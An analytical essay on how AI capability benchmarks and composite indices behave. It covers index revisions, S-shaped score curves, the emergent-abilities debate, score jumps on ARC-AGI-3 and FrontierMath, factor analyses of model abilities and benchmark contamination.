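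But an average does not adjust for difficulty. If Artificial Analysis replaced the second test with a harder one on which the same model scored 30, the model's index score would fall from 62 to 42. In the ECI, the harder test would get a higher D, and the low result would not in itself lower the model's ECI score.

Artificial Analysis often changes the tests in its index, which went through five major versions and many smaller ones between January 2024 and November 2026. Two revisions took effect on 5 and 6 August 2025, just before GPT-5 came out, and together added three tests and removed two. These changes make the index a poor record of progress, though there are good reasons for them. Models saturate old tests, developers may train on public questions, and a company choosing a model in 2026 wants to know how well it handles long projects rather than school mathematics.

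The effect was especially large in September 2026. These are the scores of four models under version 4.1.1, which began in August, and version 4.3, which replaced it within weeks, after a short-lived version 4.2:

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Ratio of new to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | 0.87 |
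| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | 0.77 |

The best score fell from 66 to 53 between the two versions, although no model had become worse. A chart that joined them would wrongly show AI capability falling sharply during a year of rapid progress. Revisions can also raise scores without any model improving. The Artificial Analysis update of 6 August 2026 raised scores slightly by improving the grading, and version 4.2 gave programs more time to run, so correct but slow code no longer counted as a failure.

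Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) ran into this problem in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, where they needed a consistent measure of capability from 2024 to 2026 to track how quickly AI models lose commercial value. When they compared the same models before and after revisions of the Artificial Analysis index, the median ratio of new score to old was between 0.56 and 0.88, depending on the revision. At those ratios, an unchanged model with 60 points would drop to between 34 and 53.

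They therefore fitted their own item-response model to the individual test results, with GPT-4o (May 2024) set at zero. For some purposes they also used a chain-linked index, which covers every model. Chain-linking, which economists use for price indices, converts one scale into another using items measured under both the old and the new version.

Chain-linking removes most of a general drop in scores, but it can't make two versions of an index equivalent. In the table above, a conversion factor of 0.8 works well for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, but it would give 49 points to both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 53 and 47. The new tests changed the models' relative scores as well as the general level. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, keeps scores from different versions separate and records the date of each set, which is safer.

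### Why GPT-6 Astra gained on one index and not the other

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 61 on 3 September. The tie did not mean that the models performed alike. Astra was much better on some tests and slightly worse on others, and the weights determined how these differences added up. The table estimates the effect of each change by multiplying it by the test's weight, which Artificial Analysis had set in June:

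| Test | Weight | Change from Sol to Astra | Approximate effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not inventing facts (AA-Omniscience) | 4% | +41 points | +1.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, hard academic questions | 12% | +6 points | +0.7 |
| Factual accuracy (AA-Omniscience) | 8% | +4 points | +0.3 |
| GDPval-AA v2, tasks from 44 occupations | 20% | −80 Elo points | −0.8 |
| τ³-Bench Banking, customer support | 14% | −2 to −3 points | −0.3 to −0.4 |
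| SciCode, scientific programming | 8% | −2 to −3 points | −0.2 |
| AA-LCR, reasoning over long documents | 6% | −2 to −3 points | −0.1 to −0.2 |

Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons. The estimate for GDPval-AA assumes that 2,000 Elo points span the full range from 0 to 100, as in another test that Artificial Analysis runs. These changes add up to a gain of about 1 point, so small losses on the three remaining tests and rounding would be enough for a tie.

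Astra's largest improvement over Sol was in declining to answer questions it would otherwise get wrong. It gave a wrong answer instead of declining 51% of the time, compared with 92% for Sol, but this test had the smallest weight in the index. Agent and coding tasks made up 58% of the index, and Astra scored lower than Sol on three of the four tests in those categories.

Mathematics had even less effect on the result. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. But the Artificial Analysis index has had no dedicated mathematics test since January 2026, when version 4.0 dropped AIME 2025, a school competition paper. The index still included some mathematics through Humanity's Last Exam, where it is one of many subjects.

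The ECI includes mathematics benchmarks, which Epoch AI also uses to calculate a separate mathematics index. In autumn 2026, Astra scored 170 on this index and 164 on the equivalent one for software engineering. Both use the same scale as the main ECI, so Astra did as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with an overall score of 170. On 23 October, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon had overall scores of 166, just behind Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Strength in mathematics therefore probably helped Astra set its record. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* for 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 has since beaten this record with 174.

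The ECI also gives some subjects more weight than others, although nobody sets the weights by hand. Steep benchmarks with little noise have more influence on the fit, and so do subjects that many benchmarks cover. If Epoch AI added five more mathematics benchmarks, the score of a model that was unusually good at mathematics would probably rise.

The tie on the Artificial Analysis index lasted one day. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis released version 4.2, on which Astra led Sol by 4 points. The new version halved the weight of GDPval-AA to 10% and cut that of the banking test from 14% to 5%. It also added AA-Briefcase (15%), which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, and GDP.pdf (10%), which tests reasoning about long professional documents. Astra did better than Sol on both. Artificial Analysis had been preparing these changes for months and had delayed them to keep the index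 stable while several major models came out.

Version 4.3, released later that month, widened the gap to 6 points, with Astra at 53 and Sol at 47. Almost 2 of those points came from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder test of command-line work, on which Artificial Analysis measured 59.1% for Astra and 39.9% for Sol. The measured gain from one model to the next thus went from 0 to 4 to 6 points within a month.

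## How steady improvement can produce a sudden rise in a score

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7%. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports ECI scores of 162 and 166 for the same two models. A large jump on one test can therefore accompany a fairly modest change in general ability. Four things can turn steady improvement into a large jump: the limits of a percentage scale, all-or-nothing marking, pass marks, and the habit of choosing tests that current models fail.

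### Floors, ceilings and the steep middle

A percentage can't fall below 0 or rise above 100, so a model's score usually traces an S-shaped curve as its ability grows. Suppose ability rises by one unit every three months, on a test that follows the ECI's logistic curve with a discrimination of 1:

| Month | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability minus difficulty | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
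| Expected score | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

The score gains 3 points in the first three months and 23 points between months 9 and 12, although ability grows by the same amount in both periods. Someone who tested only the models from months 6 and 18 would see the score jump from 12% to 88% in a year.

Researchers find the same shape when they plot scores against computing power. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits this curve to the pass rate, R, of a model during reinforcement learning:

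R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R0 is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far, and B sets the steepness. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. If B is 1, a hundredfold increase in compute, from a tenth of Cmid to ten times Cmid, takes the model from 9% to 91% of the possible gain. The hundredfold increases before and after that each add only 9 percentage points. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar curve for pretraining. As the logarithm of compute increases, the score that developers can expect to reach after further training rises and then levels off.

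Scores of zero cause forecasters the most trouble, because a model that scores zero might be just below the test's range or far below it. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives models hints of varying strength so that weaker models score above zero. It then fits a single curve relating scores to both compute and hint strength, and uses small models to estimate how large ones will score without hints.

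### Long tasks marked all or nothing

If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and one mistake spoils the result, it completes n steps with probability p^n. Small gains in p then have large effects on long tasks:

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
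| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

On a 20-step task, raising per-step reliability from 90% to 99% lifts the success rate from 12% to 82%. This is a real improvement rather than an artifact of the marking, since mistakes fall tenfold, from one step in 10 to one in 100, and a user who needs the whole task done gets almost seven times as many finished tasks. Still, the number of finished tasks can jump even when the underlying skill improves steadily.

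The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't repair them. A model that checks its own work will do better than the scores in the table, and learning to check could itself produce a steep rise in its score.

### Pass marks and tests just out of reach

A pass mark turns gradual improvement into a sudden rise in the score. The AGI Score gives 4 points for an error rate below 5% on short factual questions and none for a higher rate. Suppose the first model in a series has an error rate of 40% and each later model makes a quarter fewer errors than the one before. The eighth model gets 5.3% of the questions wrong and receives no points. The ninth gets 4.0% wrong and receives all 4, though its error rate fell by the same proportion as before.

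Benchmark designers also prefer tests that current models fail, since an easy test would soon be useless. When Epoch AI launched its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024, all six models it tried solved fewer than 2% of the problems, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, which has a discrimination of 0.21, a model has to gain about 29 ECI points to go from 2% to 90%. At 14 points a year, Epoch AI's figure for the best reasoning models, this takes about two years, and going from 20% to 80% takes only 11 months. A new hard test will therefore probably show a steep rise within a few years even if progress never speeds up. With dozens of benchmarks in use, people can nearly always find one to quote whose scores are in the middle range, where they rise fastest.

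### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

Researchers argued about these effects well before GPT-5. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, but those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did far better.

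Wei and colleagues already suspected that all-or-nothing marking partly explained sudden rises in scores. On six tasks, they found that as small models got larger, they assigned more probability to the right answers, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they considered the explanation incomplete, partly because sudden gains also appeared on classification tasks, which don't involve a chain of steps.

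Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, went further and put the suddenness down mainly to the choice of metric. Their argument uses the repeated-step calculation. Let p be the probability that a model gets one token right (a token is a word fragment or, here, a digit), and suppose p rises smoothly with model size. For an answer of L tokens,

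accuracy ≈ p^L, but expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

If a five-digit answer counts as correct only when every digit is right, and errors on each digit are independent, raising the chance of getting each digit right from 50% to 70% to 90% raises accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%. The first step adds 14 percentage points and the second adds 42. Over the same two steps, the average number of wrong digits falls steadily, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

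They tested this in three ways. First, they gave four GPT-3 models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden gain became a smooth one. Using more questions also showed that the small models' accuracy was low but above chance. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. Next, they examined published claims about BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. Of its 39 preferred metrics, two all-or-nothing ones, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. Finally, they made image-processing networks, which had no history of such jumps, appear to gain an ability suddenly by choosing a sharp enough metric.

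*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is the most substantial reply. The team trained more than 30 models on the same text and plotted their results on 12 tests against pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Models with the same loss did equally well whatever their size, so a small model with enough training could match a larger one. On eight tests, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were two exams and two sets of mathematical word problems, models stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2.

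Du and colleagues then rescored the exams with two continuous metrics, and the threshold remained. One metric, the Brier score (a measure of prediction error), improved before the threshold, but they argue that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model is better at the task. Even if they are right, their result is less dramatic than the word "emergent" suggests, because performance started to improve at the threshold but climbed gradually from there, without a sudden jump.

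More recently, researchers have mostly stopped asking whether emergence as a whole is real. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) both list metric artefacts and true breaks tied to loss as separate possibilities. The latter also advises checking continuous scores alongside evidence of what the model has learned, across several sizes and random starting points. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the choice of metric also depends on what counts as mastering a task. For example, an answer to a sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong, even though it shows progress.

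Random starting points matter more than participants in the earlier debate recognized. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of models on addition and tested whether they could handle longer sums. At many model sizes, the copies fell into two clusters, one good and one poor. Developers usually train only one large model of each size, so progress looks smooth if successive models fall in the same cluster, but looks like a breakthrough if one falls in the poor cluster and the next in the good one. The clusters differ in real ability, but when the jump appears depends partly on chance.

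Forecasts also depend on having models close enough in compute to extrapolate from. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicted a model's pass rates from those of models trained with less compute, and got reliable results only when the largest of these used at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. A gain may therefore surprise people simply because nobody tested the models in between.

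### ARC-AGI-3: from 0.5% to 99.9%

When the games in ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. R&D World reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. In September, Astra reached 99.9%. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities".

However, the 0.50% and 99.9% scores come from different test conditions. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The 99.9% set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%.

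Software accounts for much of the rest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on them. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. Full marks did not require a new model. Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) notes that Nvidia reported 100% on all 25 public games with its own software in August, before Astra came out. TNW identifies the model used with that software as Claude Opus 5. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar result with the same model, which scores about 30% in the standard set-up.

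Several intermediate scores exist for the standard set-up. The right-hand column below shows them as log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)). If a test follows the logistic curve, equal gains in ability produce equal gains in log-odds.

| Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | −5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | +0.5 |

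Sol scored 7 points higher than GPT-5.5, and Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, but both gains were about 3.0 in log-odds. On this reading, Astra continued a rapid climb that began with Sol. The log-odds figures are rough for scores near zero, though. ARC Prize measured Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, a quarter of a point below GPT-5.5, and that gap is 0.9 in log-odds.

ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out how a game functions, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Progress came mostly from understanding more of the games, not from steadily needing fewer actions, although the scoring rule would quadruple a model's score each time it halved its actions. In most games, each level builds on what the player learned in earlier ones, so a single insight can unlock several levels.

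Sol and Astra are 3.0 apart on ARC-AGI-3 in log-odds, which undoes the S-curve, but only 4 points apart on the ECI. For both figures to reflect the same gain in general ability, ARC-AGI-3's discrimination would have to be about 0.75, more than three times that of the original ARC-AGI. Its discrimination may be that high, since its games share one format, or Astra may have improved much more at learning unfamiliar games than it did in general. Astra's score on this one benchmark isn't enough to tell which.

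### FrontierMath Tier 4: from 6% to 98%

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, with problems that can take a specialist days. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model in July 2025, solved 6.3% of them (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026. The records in between rose fairly steadily. Epoch AI reports 13% for GPT-5 Pro (*FrontierMath Tier 4*), 19% for Gemini 3 Pro (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*), 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro (*New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*) and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro (*GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

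| When | Model | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 1 | 6% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 13% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | 31% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 98% |

The 50-point gap between GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 coincides with a change in the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed problems after an audit found errors in 42% of problems across the whole benchmark. Mantell and Stewart report that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected and 7 removed problems out of the original 50.

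The best estimate of the effect comes from GPT-5.5, which was tested on both versions. Digital Applied, drawing on published leaderboards, reports that it scored about 35% on version 1 and 72.5% on version 2. On the private problems that count towards the score, 35% is 17 out of 48. If Epoch AI had removed seven problems that GPT-5.5 could not solve, the same 17 correct answers would have raised its score to 41%. Solving all 12 corrected problems as well would have raised it to 71%. The corrections could therefore explain nearly the whole rise, but only if GPT-5.5 solved almost every corrected problem, so chance or different test settings may also have contributed. The scores have a margin of error of about 7 points, so a more exact estimate isn't possible.

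The change of version also exaggerates a single developer's gains. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compares Fable 5's 88% with Claude Opus 4.5's score of below 10% in early 2026. The earlier score predates the corrections, and the comparison omits Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 56% on version 2.

Epoch AI had changed the conditions once before, in November 2025, when it gave models ten times as many tokens because they kept running out. It re-ran only some recent, high-performing models, so part of the rise between October and January may come from the larger token allowance.

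These changes don't explain most of the progress. On version 1 alone, scores rose from 6% to 38%. On version 2, they rose from 72.5% for GPT-5.5 to 88% for Fable 5 and 97.6% for Astra, which solved all but one of the 41 private problems. The S-curve explains why scores rise fastest in the middle, but not why models crossed that range in little over a year. Some of the speed was probably specific to mathematics, since Astra's score on Epoch AI's mathematics index is 4 points above its general score.

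Tier 4 can show almost no further improvement. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol in Epoch AI's late September run. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom introduce a new test just beyond the ability of current models, with 68 unsolved problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem. If models keep improving at a steady pace, scores on this test may also jump within a few years.

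### When averaging smooths the steps

A composite score should rise more smoothly than its component scores if the components rise at different times. For example, if ten tests each have a discrimination of 1 and their difficulties are spaced 2 units apart, one unit of extra ability raises the average by about 5 points across most of the range. If all ten are equally difficult, the same unit adds up to 24 points, and the average rises as steeply as the score on a single test.

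The tests in a composite often cover a similar range of difficulty, because designers choose them at about the same time and for the same models. When an organisation replaces several saturated tests with harder ones, scores on the new tests all start near the minimum and may well begin to rise steeply at about the same time.

A shared cause can also make the average score rise suddenly, even if the tests differ in difficulty. Suppose each of ten tests jumps by 50 points at some stage. The average rises 5 points at a time if each jump comes with a different model, but 30 points at once if a single change in training causes six of the jumps.

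Both patterns occur in practice. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average result on HumanEval, a programming test, from models trained with as little as a thousandth of its compute, although larger models did worse on some individual problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the average of five benchmarks rises more smoothly during reinforcement learning than some of the individual scores, and warns that a good fit to the average doesn't make each benchmark predictable. In the same experiments, training on mathematics and code together made scores rise more steeply on all five benchmarks, and averaging can't cancel a gain that every test shares.

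The AGI Score is vulnerable to such jumps because many of its points depend on pass marks and because image and audio support added several abilities at once. The ECI is less vulnerable because it accounts for each benchmark's S-curve and combines about 40 benchmarks, but a training method that improves results on most of them will still move the index.

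## Whether composite scores measure general ability

A training method that raises scores on most benchmarks at once may have raised general ability, or it may have improved something narrower that the benchmarks share, such as skill at short questions with one correct answer. Which of these a composite score reflects is a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its makers say it measures.

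*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) uses mathematics as an example of how to check whether tests measure an ability. If several tests all measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should do well on the others. Their mathematics scores should also agree more closely with each other than with scores in geography or history, since otherwise the tests may only measure how good a model is at benchmarks. The tests should also cover the whole ability, so a set without geometry would be a poor measure of mathematics. The scores should predict something outside the tests, such as whether a model can work out someone's taxes. Finally, a given score should mean the same thing for every model that gets it, and for people too if the test comes from psychology.

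### One factor or several

Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI puts the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks at 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

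To find out how many abilities underlie this agreement, researchers use factor analysis or a related method, principal component analysis. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply factor analysis to language models, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They found three factors, which they interpret as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text).

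Most later studies found one dominant factor. Kearns summarises two from 2024, one by Ilić and Gignac and one by Ruan and colleagues, and adds his own. The other later studies in the table are Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors (33%, 31% and 17%) |
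| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | About 80% by the first component, 97% by the first three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by a general factor |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% by the largest of five factors (as a share of what the factors jointly explain) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by the first component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by a single factor |

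In people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation, so models look more one-dimensional than people. However, the figure for models depends on which tests are included. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component accounts for only about half of the variation in the data behind the ECI, which include tests of vision, games and computer use. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) covers 60 models and 44 tasks and splits broad abilities such as language understanding into several narrower ones.

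The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found conflict less with a dominant general factor than they seem to. The researchers rotated the factors, a standard step that makes each one easier to interpret but also spreads the variation more evenly between them. The factors were also correlated, at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor may well underlie them. The analysis covered only 29 models, and the fit was poor.

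Kearns' results also changed with the method. When he analysed the raw scores, one factor dominated. When he corrected the scores for the S-curve before analysing them, much as the ECI does, he instead found three factors of 41%, 37% and 14%. He attributes the dominant factor to model size and recommends a method that takes size into account. But the three factors appeared whether or not he included size, so they seem to result from the S-curve correction.

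Krakauer argues that the dominant factor weakened when reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, its share of the variation in scores fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024. If the factor did weaken, a single score became a poorer summary of ability during the period that includes the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But the 64% comes from only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. The 75% for 156 models is better evidence and suggests that a strong common factor still exists.

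### Why models' scores rise together

A common factor doesn't have to be a single faculty. Suppose two developers each release a model in 2023 and another in 2025, and the one that is better at mathematics is always worse at coding:

| | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A, 2023 | 20% | 30% |
| Developer B, 2023 | 30% | 20% |
| Developer A, 2025 | 80% | 90% |
| Developer B, 2025 | 90% | 80% |

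Within each year, the two skills are perfectly negatively correlated. Across all four models, the correlation is 0.95, only because the newer models are better at both. Krakauer and Epoch AI both warn that a wide range of release dates inflates correlations this way. Krakauer adds that most language models learn from overlapping internet text, and that developers work to improve their results on the same well-known benchmarks. None of these conditions has a close parallel among people taking an IQ test.

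Model size has a similar effect, since larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Across Kearns's 19 tasks, the average correlation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that size could predict. Most of the correlation therefore remains, but it could still reflect the amount and quality of training data, which differ a lot between models of the same size.

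Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, each ability has to be improved separately, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them to meet customers' demand for models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

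If a single general ability drives scores across benchmarks, a sudden rise in a composite score would be a sudden rise in that ability. If the scores instead depend on separate work on each skill, the rise could mean that a developer had finished many pieces of that work in time for the same release.

There is some evidence for each. Epoch AI found a weak second component in its data, on which Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. These models were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which matches Anthropic's priorities and slightly favours the contingent world. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, which is hard to explain with a single ability. On the other side, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have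 improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, although developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. Models also build large programs nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. As of August 2026, Epoch AI still listed the reason for the correlations as an open question.

Researchers disagree about what the general factor means even in people. Krakauer distinguishes the well-established statistical pattern from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. One alternative explanation, more than a century old, is that different tests draw on overlapping sets of many small processes, so their results correlate without any such capacity. Models' benchmark scores could correlate for the same reason.

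### Human categories applied to machines

CHC theory groups abilities by how they vary together among people. People who can repeat long lists of digits tend to do well on other tasks that involve holding information in mind, so psychologists use digit lists to test working memory. A language model has the digits in its input the whole time and only needs to copy them, so its success is much weaker evidence that it will do well on other working memory tasks. For example, GPT-5 gets full marks for working memory in text but only 1 point out of 4 for pictures.

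According to Kearns, Ilić and Gignac tried to sort benchmark results into CHC abilities, including reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. The results did fit a general factor plus a second factor that combined reading and writing with subject knowledge. Burnell and colleagues also found that recall of facts from Wikipedia correlated with reading comprehension. The AGI Score treats knowledge and literacy as separate domains, so if they are largely one ability in models, it counts that ability twice. Neither study is decisive, because both used older models and text-only tests that weren't designed to fit CHC theory. Nobody can yet run the same check on the AGI Score, because two models are too few to show which of its domains vary together.

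*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) goes further and calls it an "ontological error" to take AI scores on human tests as strong evidence of human-like traits. It objects that psychologists fitted and checked these tests on people. Using them to compare people with machines requires measurement invariance, meaning that the test relates to the underlying trait in the same way in both groups.

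The clearest failures of invariance come from personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Dorner and colleagues (2023) in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers also didn't group into the five traits found in people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from tests of sexism, racism and morality. But these results are weak evidence against the AGI Score, because a habit of agreeing doesn't help much on a test with right and wrong answers.

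*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that early studies found models matched or beat people at reasoning by analogy on tests like Raven's matrices, but later studies found that performance often collapsed when researchers changed the task slightly. The models' scores therefore did not indicate a skill that carries over to similar puzzles, as a person's score usually does. The studies predate GPT-5, so they may no longer describe the best models.

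Hendrycks and colleagues have a good reply to part of this criticism. Their standard is a well-educated adult, so it makes sense to test what such adults can do, however a machine's abilities are organised. They include simple tests of basic abilities, where a strength is less likely to hide a weakness. They don't fix the questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time. They also advise graders to reword questions or try similar ones to catch memorised answers.

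This makes a strong case for using the AGI Score as a checklist, but a weaker one for treating the total as a measure of general ability, because that depends on how the abilities relate to each other in machines. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge gaps in coverage. Their examples are in English and culturally specific, and their knowledge tests cover only selected subjects. Many tasks also need several abilities at once. Understanding a film, for instance, takes vision, hearing and working memory, so a weakness in one can lower the score for another.

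### Leaked questions and training aimed at tests

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in a model's training data. The model may then answer from memory. Contamination is hard to prevent once questions are public, and researchers can leak questions by accident. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites an audit of 255 studies that used ChatGPT. In that audit, Balloccu and colleagues (2024) found that researchers had exposed roughly 4.7 million benchmark samples to OpenAI's models in about a year.

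Developers can also raise a score without using the actual questions, by training a model on many tasks of the same kind. This is legitimate, and it may really make the model better at those tasks. But if a composite score is read as a measure of general ability, the improvement also counts as evidence of ability on other tasks, where the model may have improved little or not at all. Epoch AI uses "benchmaxxing" for the extreme case, in which developers prioritize high scores while their models lag in the abilities the benchmarks are supposed to measure.

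Test design and test conditions cause further problems. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a review in which Bean and colleagues (2025) examined whether 445 benchmarks from leading conferences were valid measures of their subjects and made eight recommendations for better design. Ho and colleagues note that the results they collected from outside sources were generally not produced with the same supporting software for every model. Two models with the same score may therefore have had different amounts of help from that software.

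### When the order is sound but the distances are not

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much suspect benchmarks can affect a composite score. To estimate how fast AI prices were falling after adjusting for quality, Zhu built a quality measure from 4,605 scores for 782 models, using a method similar to the ECI's. Ten older benchmarks serve as anchors, linking early models to recent ones.

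Zhu then checked whether models of equal overall capability did better or worse on an anchor depending on their release year. They did on six of the nine anchors he could test. Contamination would produce this pattern, since later models have had more chance to train on the questions, but models from different years differ in other ways too. He had planned a more direct test comparing models released before and after a benchmark's publication, but this was impossible for seven of the ten anchors because nearly all the models came out afterwards.

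When Zhu rebuilt the scale without the six suspect anchors, the order of the models hardly changed. The two versions had a rank correlation of 0.998 across 496 models. The estimated fall in prices changed a great deal under two of his three ways of handling measurement error:

| How Zhu handled error in the capability estimates | Yearly price fall, all ten anchors | Yearly price fall, six removed | Change in log points |
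|---|---|---|---|
| Treated each estimate as exact | 59% | 32% | 0.51 |
| Pulled uncertain estimates towards the average of similar models | 53% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Drew many plausible values for each model | 40% | 29% | 0.17 |

A fall of 0.51 log points a year is about 40%. Economists use log points because yearly changes can be added together. Zhu chose the method in the bottom row before he began, and its change of 0.17 (95% interval −0.32 to 0.67) could be due to chance. He also explains that this method tends to understate how closely price follows capability. The other two changes are clearly different from zero, but he doesn't know which method is right.

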